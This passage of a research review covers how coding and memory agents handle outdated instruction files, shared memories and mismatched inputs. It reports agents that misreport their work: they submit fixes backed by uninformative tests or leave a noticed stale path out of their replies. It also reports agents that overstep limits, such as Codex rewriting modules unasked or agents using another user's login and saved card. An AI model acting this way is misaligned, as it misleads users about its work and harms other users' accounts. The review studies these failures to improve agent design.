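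A test that also passes on the original, broken code can't show that an agent has fixed the bug. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) reran agents' tests on the broken code and on the developers' own fix, and found that 46.0% of the passing results they could compare gave no information about the bug. Such tests can still show that a change hasn't broken something else. But in 23.8% of runs without added feedback, the agent submitted its fix with no better passing evidence than this. A passing test can therefore give false reassurance, though the weak tests in this study didn't come from outdated instructions.

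### What the agents told the user

In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, the agent used an old path in 133 runs and went on to find the right one in 130 of them. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the outdated path.

Sonnet accounted for 17 of those 21 replies, all in pyflow. It mentioned the old test folder in 17 of the 20 runs in which the bug report named the faulty function, but in none of the 20 with a vague report. With specific reports, it usually ran the stale command while checking its fix, whereas with vague ones it ran the command earlier, while trying to reproduce the bug. An agent may be more likely to report a problem that affected its final check. But each bug came with only one type of report, so differences between the bugs could also explain the result.

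As in the tests with flawed image requests, noticing a problem did not always lead to a warning. While working on aghub, Haiku often remarked that the folders didn't match CLAUDE.md, but in the 24 runs where it used the old folder, only one final reply reported the mismatch. In some runs it pointed out other outdated parts of the file and explained that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug.

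No reply suggested correcting the stale line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the agents had only been asked to fix a bug, but not mentioning the stale line is harder to defend, since one sentence in the reply would have let the maintainer correct it.

### Instructions that conflict with the code

A missing folder produces an error, even if the agent hides it, but an outdated coding convention may not, because the agent can usually still follow it. Xu and Wu studied this problem with 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code used different conventions. In one project, the file called for status messages to be written with the print command, but the existing code used a different system called logging. Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions, so a model's general preference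 for logging could not determine the results.

Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. Their choices followed the instruction file 90.1% of the time and the existing code 4.2% of the time.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. Under this instruction, the agent was to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%. The table gives each agent's results from 80 runs with the sentence and 80 without it.

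| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Replies that mentioned a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always recognised the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply, it treated the code as wrong, describing the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md. Sonnet mentioned the problem much more often here than in pyflow, where it mentioned the stale folder in 17 of 40 runs. This may be because a conflict over conventions affects the code the user receives, whereas in pyflow Sonnet had already found a way around the missing folder.

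The added sentence contained two instructions, one about which source to follow and one about reporting conflicts. The experiment doesn't show what either would do alone. The second might have been enough to make Codex mention conflicts, and it would have left the choice of convention open.

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message with an instruction to follow it exactly, while the code arrives as tool output, which models are usually trained to give less authority to protect against prompt injection. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not present the same written convention as tool output. Agents may be more likely to follow an explicit rule than a pattern they have to infer from examples.

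### Correcting a line or deleting it

Deleting an outdated line is easier than working out what should replace it. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that deletion can help when the line concerns a convention. They gave agents code that demonstrated good practice, along with a written standard that matched it, one that prescribed worse practice, or none. The agents chose the better practice 100% of the time with the good standard, 0% with the bad one and 33% with none. A wrong standard was therefore worse than none, but agents given only the code usually didn't follow its example.

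Deleting the outdated test command from pyflow's instruction file saved Sonnet no work. It typically made 7.8 tool calls whether the line was outdated or missing, because without a documented command it first had to find one that worked. In aghub, agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of runs after the researchers removed the line that named it. Only correcting the lines prevented every use of an old path.

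Claude Code has an audit command that looks for references to missing files and commands and proposes edits, but someone has to run it. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that software could also check the paths in an instruction file whenever it loads the file, and that agents should treat a run with no tests as a failure. They did not test either idea.

### Whether following the file was a mistake

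An agent may not always be right to follow existing code over a written convention. Xu and Wu treated the instruction file as outdated in all 40 projects, but the feature requests didn't mention conventions. When the file specified `print` and the code used `logging`, an agent had little basis for deciding whether the file was outdated or the team wanted new code to use `print`.

Some teams deliberately write instructions that their existing code doesn't follow. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries, and confirmed that existing code broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

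One of these rules tells agents not to use MUI, a library for building web pages, because the team is removing it. The code imported MUI in 132 places when someone wrote the rule and in 74 at the time of the study. An agent that copied the existing code would add to the work of removing it. The sentence Xu and Wu tested could cause this error, although the agent would probably report the inconsistency. Their 91.4% is how often agents followed the code, so a high score would be a bad result in a project like this one.

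Codex's behavior in 20 of its runs is harder to justify. Asked to add a feature, it also rewrote existing modules to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Even a team that wanted the new convention would probably want to approve such a large change first. Claude Code usually followed the written rule in new code and mentioned the conflict, which was more reasonable, provided that someone read the reply.

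Ghimire and Damian suggest that instruction files should describe the intended design, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For instance, a team could write that it is moving from print to logging and that some older modules still use print. An agent could then use logging in new code and leave the older modules alone unless asked to rewrite them.

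## One user's conventions applied to another user

An instruction file is meant for everyone who works on the code, but an assistant that serves a whole team may also apply rules that one person meant only for a single request. This can happen when the assistant has a *shared memory*, a store of notes and past solutions that all users' sessions add to and later sessions draw on. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes such a store inside a company, where a solution found in one developer's work can also help colleagues' agents.

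In the hospital example from Yang and colleagues, the agent applied one user's reading of "last year" (the past 12 months) to a question from a later user, who meant the calendar year. The wrong answer, 2, was believable, so the later user had no reason to suspect an error.

### Contamination without an attacker

Yang and colleagues call such harmful reuse *unintentional cross-user contamination*. They distinguish three types, according to what the later user inherits.

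| Type | What the first user wanted | What the later user asked for | What the later user got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic (what a term means) | Microbiology cultures counted as lab tests | The five most frequent lab tests | A list that includes cultures |
| Transformation (how to process a result) | Hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" | The number of visits by another patient | "nonzero" instead of 1 |
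| Procedural (how to do the work) | Each procedure counted once per patient | The three most frequent procedures | A ranking by number of patients |

They tested two systems, EHRAgent and MURMUR. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. It stores each question with the code that answered it, and for a new question it retrieves the four most similar examples to imitate. They ran it on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates an assistant in a Slack workspace, where everyone's conversations stay in the assistant's context. This resembles leftover text in one long conversation, except that other people wrote it.

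The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable in their original setting and paired each with up to three later tasks. The table shows the share of runs in their matched comparison that the earlier conversation contaminated.

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
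| Overall | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to how each system stores conventions. In EHRAgent, a new definition or a rounding rule sits in one identifiable place in a stored example, so it is easy to copy, while a way of working is spread over the whole solution. On Slack, the agent treats definitions and working habits from the conversation as house rules, but a formatting preference rarely makes a message wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the Slack figure for each type of convention is based on only three conventions.

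The researchers chose later tasks that were related to the conventions, so the overall rates show how often a convention spreads when a closely related request follows, not how often this happens in a real team. EHRAgent's memory held only four examples before the earlier conversation and five after it, so the new example was almost certain to be among the four retrieved, whereas it might never be retrieved from a store with thousands of entries.

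Adding the fifth example also displaced one of the original four from the prompt. Some of the failures may therefore come from losing a useful example rather than gaining a harmful one. Storing the same question without the convention would help separate these two causes. The only model tested was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may copy their examples less closely.

In eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and in the rest the agent gave no answer. In MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures. A user who asks for a number and gets "nonzero" will notice the error, though Yang and colleagues describe all the wrong answers as silent. A ranking of procedures by the wrong count is much harder to spot.

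### Cleaning a conversation before storing it

The researchers then added a cleaning step before anything entered the shared memory. GPT-4o rewrote each conversation, keeping the task, the facts and the solution steps, and removing personal preferences, local definitions and special procedures. If it couldn't separate the two, it stored nothing. In the hospital example, it should keep the question about last year's patients and drop the remark about 12 months. The next table gives the contamination rates before and after this step.

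| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| Overall | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the conventions existed only as text. EHRAgent also stores code, and the cleaning step could remove a convention from the question while leaving it in the code.

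In one case, a user wanted only the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, without a plus or minus sign. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step deleted the user's remark but kept the code, and a later user who asked for the change with its sign got 26 instead of −1. The size of that change is 1, so the code didn't do what the first user wanted either.

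A rounding rule may be a single function call that software could find and delete, but a procedural convention can determine which tables the code combines and in what order, so no single line contains it. MIMIC-III is also more complicated, with 17 tables, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes the agent rely more on old code.

The cleaning step might do less well in ordinary use, where a team would invent conventions that the step's instructions don't mention. Those instructions gave examples of what to remove, including rounding, dates shortened to the month and counts reduced to zero or nonzero, and all of these are among the 34 test conventions. The researchers also didn't report how much useful material the step removed, which matters because an agent that stored nothing would have had no contamination.

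### A note without its conditions

A spreadsheet from the wrong company may have that company's name in the header, but a stored note that "last year" means the past 12 months reads the same whether it is the hospital's official definition or one person's choice. If it is official, the agent should follow it. Even a more careful model can't tell which it is from the note, because the note doesn't include whose definition it was or what it was for. Stored code can be even less informative, since a line that selects the past 12 months doesn't show that anyone chose between two meanings of "last year".

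Memory software can lose this information during normal use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests several sets of instructions for writing memories. One set, modelled on the memory product Mem0, calls for one short statement per memory and no information about where the memory came from. "For this client, I'd like the figures in euros" could easily become "The user prefers figures in euros", which is wrong for every other client.

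Memories can also lose the signs that something was temporary. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines whether models preserve the difference between statements like "I'm working from the Leeds office" and "I work at the Leeds office" when they write memories. One model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, kept phrases such as "for now" more often than it kept the difference in verb form.

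Rewriting notes repeatedly can make the loss worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles, all of which it solved without notes. They then had it write and repeatedly update notes on the same puzzles, with the correct solutions available, and its success rate with those notes fell to a little over half. This happened partly because the rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the lesson interfered with other tasks. Keeping the original records alongside the notes would preserve those conditions but take more space.

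### Naming the owner

If the missing information is the problem, writing it down should help. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested this with stored passwords, where using the wrong person's memory has a clear result. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The researchers separated three events: another user's login reaches the prompt (E), the agent acts with it (B), and the other user's account changes (S). In this environment, the chance of harm is

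P(S) = P(E) × P(B given E) × P(S given B)

When one store held all users' past logins, a search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. But the agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

The researchers then made the mistake much easier to make by replacing the user's own login for one app with another person's and listing it among credentials from "my previous sessions". All seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 31 and changed the other person's account in 15 of those, so the formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. The prompt was worded almost as an instruction to use the login, and the only clue that it was wrong was a username that didn't match the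 user's name. When the user's own login was put back beside the wrong one, Sonnet never used the wrong one.

One experiment tested the effect of ownership using two versions of a note about an earlier session, identical except that only one named the person that session had served. Agents used the wrong account in 92 of 305 runs without the name and in 1 of 305 with it. The effect also appeared when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't simply matching names with usernames.

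The position and form of the name mattered. Sonnet's misuse fell only from 31 to 28 of 35 runs with a label at the end of the line, such as "[account owner: Norman]", but fell to 3 with a label at the start. With a general instruction to use only the requester's own logins, misuse still occurred in 25 runs. A warning next to the item it concerns may therefore work better than a general rule, as long as the model connects the warning to the item.

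Labels also have to be correct. When the researchers wrongly named the current user as the owner at the start of each line, Sonnet used the other person's login in 30 of 35 runs. So and colleagues conclude that the owner's name should come from the authenticated session in which the software saved the note, and that names should supplement access controls rather than replace them. When every stored login was correct, naming owners slightly reduced performance, by three to five completed tasks per model.

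The agents rarely checked whose account they had entered. After logging in as the wrong person, Sonnet looked at the account's profile in 5 of 116 runs. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed AppWorld's official check, so a test of task success alone would have missed some of the harm. In one of these runs, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

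This was a deliberately difficult test in one simulated environment, so its rates don't show how often agents misuse accounts in practice. Also, unlike a password, which has one clear owner, an interpretation of "last year" may belong to one person, a department or the whole hospital, so a name alone may not show who should use it.

### Sharing the method but not the preference

Ownership labels have been less reliable for preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents other users' preferences as hints, labelled with their source, and told the agents not to let them override the current user's own. Some agents applied them anyway. The researchers confirmed this in 235 of 6,809 failed tasks (3.5%) in a test with simulated deliveries, shopping and travel, and in 10.7% of one model's failed tasks (Gemma 4) in a programming test. They counted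 a case only if a model reached the same verdict three times.

The proposed remedy is to share only the method. A shared note can record that a programming task requires the user's naming convention, and the agent then looks up that convention in the current user's own memory. Sharing only the method scored higher on average than sharing both the method and preferences, with all four models in both tests.

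Keeping every user's memory entirely separate would also prevent contamination, but it would lose much of the benefit. In Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, the proposed system, MIXUA, limits who can receive a note by the rule

audience ⊆ (people for whom the note is valid) ∩ (people allowed to see it)

Each note also records the situation it applies to and the session it came from. With this system, agents' task completion rate was 13–16 percentage points higher than without memory. Separate memories for each pairing of user and agent raised the rate by only 4 points. A single memory shared by everyone raised it by 11.5 points, but those agents followed users' earlier preferences no better than agents without memory.

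MIXUA also reduced the spread of preferences between users. One user's preference appeared in another's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks, compared with 5.5% and 26.3% for two simpler shared stores. But MIXUA can make a note available only to one user or to everyone, so a department's definition of "last year" would reach either too few people or too many.

Developers face the same choice when they move lessons between projects. In *MemoSync* (2026), they asked for help distinguishing memories that would work elsewhere unchanged, those that needed adapting, and those that belonged only to the old project.

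### Information that reaches the wrong colleague

A shared memory can also disclose something that a colleague shouldn't see. To schedule a meeting, an assistant may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces 265 workplace scenarios to measure such disclosures when nobody is trying to obtain the information. Each fact has two labels, one for whether it is appropriate to the task and one for which users can see it.

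A single agent gathered information for a decision, with access to all the facts and a strong privacy instruction. It included 19–50% of the facts that were inappropriate to disclose, depending on the model. Giving each user a separate agent reduced the average from 37% to 19%, but the agents gathered fewer of the facts they needed. A fact counted as disclosed if it appeared in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

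In every arrangement tested, 80–100% of runs failed in some way. This figure sounds worse than it is, because a run also failed if the agent missed a necessary fact, and the single-agent arrangement scored 100% by definition. The researchers' main conclusion is that system design helps but the models' judgment remains the bottleneck. Their results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this:

| Inappropriate fact | How often it was included |
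|---|---|
| Personal and unrelated to the task | 0.2% |
| Private detail attached to a necessary fact | 35.7% |
| Seems relevant to the decision but isn't | 42.9% |

The model was very good at leaving out facts on another subject but poor at leaving out facts that only looked relevant. A stored convention from a similar request is the second kind. The model disclosed considerably less when the researchers marked private facts and supplied cleaned versions of the necessary ones, but the researchers were then making much of the judgment for it.

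Adding memory improved the agents' work. It also reduced inappropriate disclosures in their messages to each other, partly because they sent fewer messages. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agents, through messages or memory, rose from 15–28% to 36–50%. Some of these cases are debatable, since human reviewers agreed with only 81% of the labels for who was allowed to see each fact.

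### The right person's memory in the wrong conversation

A memory can belong to the current user and still be irrelevant to the conversation. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of someone who likes Sichuan food, which might matter when they order dinner but not when they ask about the weather. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved many entries even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed before.

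*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each accompanied by irrelevant memories from other parts of the user's life. A model failed a question if a memory clearly and inappropriately influenced at least one of its three replies. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. In one common failure, the model applied the user's characteristics to another person in the question.

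The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, so people should expect lower rates in everyday use. When they swapped the memories at random between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Many of the original combinations were linked by theme or wording, which again suggests that a memory does the most harm when it seems to fit the question.

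A low failure rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgment. GPT-4o failed on only 13% of these questions, but it also failed to make full use of relevant memories on 53% of a separate set of questions that needed them. Claude Opus 4.5 did better overall, failing on 18% of the first set and 2% of the second.

Filtering memories by their similarity to the question had the same drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a strict filter reduced average leakage from 50% to zero but raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. When another model selected the memories, leakage fell to 31% and failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 19% to 27%. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the memories but grouped them by area of life, such as health or work. Their best version reduced leakage by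 8.8% on average across seven models, without making the memories less useful where they did apply.

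## When pointing out a mismatch is worth the interruption

If an analyst attaches company B's spreadsheet to a request about company A, a short question from the assistant could stop the wrong figures from reaching investors, but the same question only wastes the analyst's time when the file is correct. The assistant usually can't be sure whether the file is correct, so whether to ask depends on how likely a mismatch is and how much harm would come from missing one or from asking needlessly.

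### A rule for raising a flag

Let p be the chance that an input is misplaced, L the loss the user avoids by correcting it, r the chance that the user acts on the flag, and c the cost of the interruption. On average, a flag pays if

p × r × L > c

Suppose the name in the spreadsheet's header might be a subsidiary of company A, and the chance of a mismatch is 10%. The analyst would act on a correct warning 80% of the time, and a missed error would waste 30 minutes. The warning saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth including if it takes 20 seconds to read. If a missed error would waste only two minutes, the warning saves about 10 seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes to read, and the assistant should leave it out.

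*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar rule in LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If p now stands for the probability that the user has a certain goal, the expected utility of an action that serves this goal is

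p × (utility if the user has the goal) + (1 − p) × (utility if not)

The formula for not acting has the same form. Acting becomes the better choice when p passes the threshold p* at which the two are equal. To apply this to flags, let the action be raising a flag and let p be the chance of a mismatch again. Compared with silence, a flag gains rL − c if there is a mismatch and loses c if there isn't, so the threshold satisfies

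p* × (rL − c) = (1 − p*) × c

which gives p* = c / (rL), the same rule in another form. For the analyst, the threshold is 1.4% when an error costs 30 minutes and 21% when it costs two.

An assistant that can ask before acting needs two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it's slightly worse than doing what the user wanted. LookOut therefore did nothing when the probability that the user wanted an action was low, asked when it was middling and acted when it was high. Users could set both thresholds.

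The threshold for acting also rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because, as Horvitz points out, an unwanted interruption then does more harm. Timing matters too. In small studies of LookOut, people wanted more time with a long message than with a short one before they accepted help, so the program waited longer to offer help with long messages. A question about the spreadsheet is likewise least disruptive while the analyst is still at the keyboard, and much more disruptive if an agent raises it an hour later and then waits for someone to come back.

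### Ten thousand messages

Because most inputs are fine, most flags can be wrong even when an assistant rarely raises a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 10,000 messages and 50 contain a misplaced input. If it flags 90% of those 50 and 3% of the other messages, it raises 45 correct flags and about 299 false ones. Only 13% of its flags are right, although it leaves 97% of the ordinary messages alone.

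If each flag takes users 20 seconds to deal with, the flags take about 115 minutes altogether. If users act on every correct flag and each error would have wasted 30 minutes, the flags save 1,350 minutes. If each error would have wasted only two minutes, the flags save 90 minutes and aren't worth having. The table compares this assistant with three others.

| Assistant | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Minutes spent | Minutes saved, 30-minute errors | Minutes saved, 2-minute errors |
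|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, false alarms 3% | 45 | 299 | 13% | 115 | 1,350 | 90 |
| Detects 100%, false alarms 3% | 50 | 299 | 14% | 116 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Detects 90%, false alarms 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% | 48 | 1,350 | 90 |
| Questions every message | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% | 3,333 | 1,500 | 100 |

For small errors, catching every mismatch barely makes flags more useful, but cutting false alarms to 1% makes them worthwhile. Questioning every message wastes more time than it saves, even when errors are serious, so the high scores for required questions in *Hidden in Plain Sight* are weak evidence about ordinary use.

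The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common mistakes are. For half of its flags to be correct in this example, the assistant could raise false alarms on only 0.45% of ordinary messages. If one file in ten were wrong, it could raise them on 10% of ordinary messages and half of its flags would still be correct.

### Flagging without telling the difference

A test that counts only the errors a model catches can make a model that flags errors indiscriminately look good. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show how this happens with medical notes. They used pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. For example, one note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. Fifteen open models judged each note on its own.

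A common score for such tests is F1, which combines the share of faulty notes a model catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the notes are faulty, a model that flags every note has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. That F1 looks moderately good, although the flags don't help the user tell faulty notes from correct ones. Zhang and Beheshti therefore also counted the pairs in which a model flagged only the faulty note. The table gives average results for five of the models.

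| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | Pairs with both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 48.6% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 44.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 48.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 92.8% | 4.6% |

On the largest of the four test sets, Gemma 3-4B's F1 score was among the three highest, but its score on pairs was among the three lowest. A hospital that chose a model by F1 could end up with one that flags nearly everything.

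Tossing a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Thirteen of the 15 models got both right less often than that, but this comparison makes them look worse than they are. Models tend to give the same verdict on two nearly identical notes, which makes both outcomes rarer. The share of pairs with both right minus the share with both wrong equals the share of faulty notes flagged minus the share of correct notes flagged. For Qwen 3-32B that difference is about 21 points, so it got both wrong in only about 7% of pairs and has some ability to tell the notes apart. For Gemma 3-4B the difference is 1.4 points, which indicates almost no such ability.

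Even a model with Qwen's rates would be useless for catching rare errors. If it checked the 10,000 messages, it would raise 35 correct flags and more than 4,800 false ones.

The models often found the error but also flagged the correct version of the note. In pairs from the largest test set where a model flagged both notes, the evidence it cited for the faulty note matched the faulty sentence 69% of the time, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. Telling the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous raised or lowered the share of pairs they got right by up to 12.8 points, and at least 13 of the 15 models stayed below 25% with or without the instruction. Making a model more cautious about flagging evidently does not reliably make its flags more accurate.

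These models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones probably do better. GPT-5 mini got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs from the largest test set, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Spotting a wrong diagnosis also takes medical knowledge that isn't needed to compare a company's name with a request, so the false-alarm rates don't apply to the analyst's spreadsheet.

### Prompts that people approve by habit

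The 10,000-message example assumed that users act on every correct flag. They may not, especially if most earlier flags were wrong. Claude Code's permission prompts offer some evidence. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before many of its actions, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50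 or more other prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so habit may not explain the whole decline. The people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Testers also had less to lose in a test environment than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. Still, a 13.6% refusal rate is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

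If users respond similarly to flags about files, their response could determine whether the flags are worth raising. In the 10,000-message example with 30-minute errors, the flags save as much time as they take if users act on about 8.5% of the correct ones. At 17%, the flags save 230 minutes and take 115. At 5%, equally accurate flags still take 115 minutes but save only 68.

People can also turn the interruptions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If an assistant asks too often about harmless files, users may turn its questions off before it finds a harmful one.

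Users approve plans much less automatically than permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or a preference for another approach, not an error the user spotted. But a plan appears less often than a permission prompt and describes something the user cares about, so it may be a good place to state which file the assistant intends to use.

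Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the same study. The comparison also needs the share of safe commands it would have blocked, which the announcement doesn't include. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

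### What hospital alerts cost and prevent

Hospitals have more directly measured the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting people. Doctors who order drugs and tests on a computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open, which is similar to the analyst's mistake. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) ran a randomized trial with 4,028 staff and 901,776 ordering sessions to test whether checking the patient's identity reduces these errors (*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*).

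The researchers counted cases in which someone placed an order, quickly cancelled it and then placed it for a different patient. Of the 223 such cases they investigated, 170 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. The measure misses errors the person never noticed, so it can't show whether the checks prevented those as well.

One group of staff saw an alert showing the patient's name, gender and age. They could dismiss it with a single click, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Another group had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. A third group had no check.

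| Check | Reduction in the odds of a wrong-patient event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm | 16% | 2–28% |
| Type in the details | 40% | 29–50% |

Typing in the patient's details prevented more than twice as many errors as clicking to confirm them, but took 6.6 seconds longer per session than ordering without a check. Typing probably works better because entering a patient's initials requires thinking about who the patient is, while a click requires no thought. An assistant could apply the same idea by asking "Which company is this summary for?" instead of "Continue with this file?" Similarly, in the Concord test, a model often did not reread a file after a bare alert that it had changed.

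Five New York emergency departments later required doctors to confirm the patient's identity after a compulsory delay of 2.5 seconds. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and that doctors spent 1.5 hours on the check for each error prevented. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

The figures fit the decision rule well. Preventing 0.6 errors per 1,000 orders at 1.5 hours each works out at about 3.2 seconds per order. With p = 0.002 and r = 0.3, the check pays if

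L > 3.2 seconds / (0.002 × 0.3) ≈ 1.5 hours

The check interrupted the doctor even though 998 orders in 1,000 were for the right patient. A drug given to the wrong patient can do far more than 1.5 hours' worth of harm, which can justify interruptions that would be absurd by the standards of the 10,000-message example. But someone would have cancelled many of the wrong orders before they reached a patient, and the average loss has to include those.

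Some cues, such as a patient's photograph in the health record, don't interrupt at all. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph was displayed. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of the cancel-and-reorder pattern with a photograph in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, photographs work about as well as having the doctor type in the patient's details, and they take none of the doctor's time.

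For the analyst, the equivalent of a photograph would be a line above every summary giving the company and quarter named in the source file. The line would appear whether or not the assistant suspected a mismatch, so the analyst could catch one the assistant had missed. If the file was the right one, checking the line would take only a glance. Unlike a stock warning that the file may be the wrong one, the line would change with the file.

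### Matching the response to the action

An assistant that suspects a mismatch can ignore it, note its assumption beside the result, ask before going on, or stop until it has the right material. The best choice depends largely on whether the user can still undo the result after reading it.

Suppose an uncaught error wastes 30 minutes of the analyst's time if the summary is a draft and 10 hours if the assistant has emailed it to investors. A note takes 5 seconds to read. The analyst acts on a correct note 80% of the time and then loses a minute because the draft was useless, but a note that arrives after the email is sent doesn't help. A question takes 30 seconds and prevents the error 90% of the time. Refusing to continue until the analyst supplies a file that names company A takes five minutes and always prevents the error. The table uses these invented figures to show the average time lost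 in seconds.

| Response | Draft, 5% chance of a mismatch | Email, 5% chance | Email, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 90 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Note the assumption | 25 | 1,805 | 7,205 |
| Ask first | 39 | 210 | 750 |
| Stop | 300 | 300 | 300 |

For the draft, the assistant should ignore the suspicion when the chance of a mismatch is below about 0.4%, add a note when it is between that and 11%, and ask a question when it is higher, but never stop. For the email, it should ask once the chance passes about 0.1% and stop once it passes 7.5%. The same evidence about the same file can therefore warrant a note for the draft and a question for the email.

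The assistant can often avoid the dilemma by making the action reversible. If it saves the email as a draft with the note at the top, the analyst can read the note before the email goes out, and nobody has to wait. Similarly, Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An assistant unsure about the spreadsheet could prepare the summary's headings and text and leave the revenue blank until the analyst replies.

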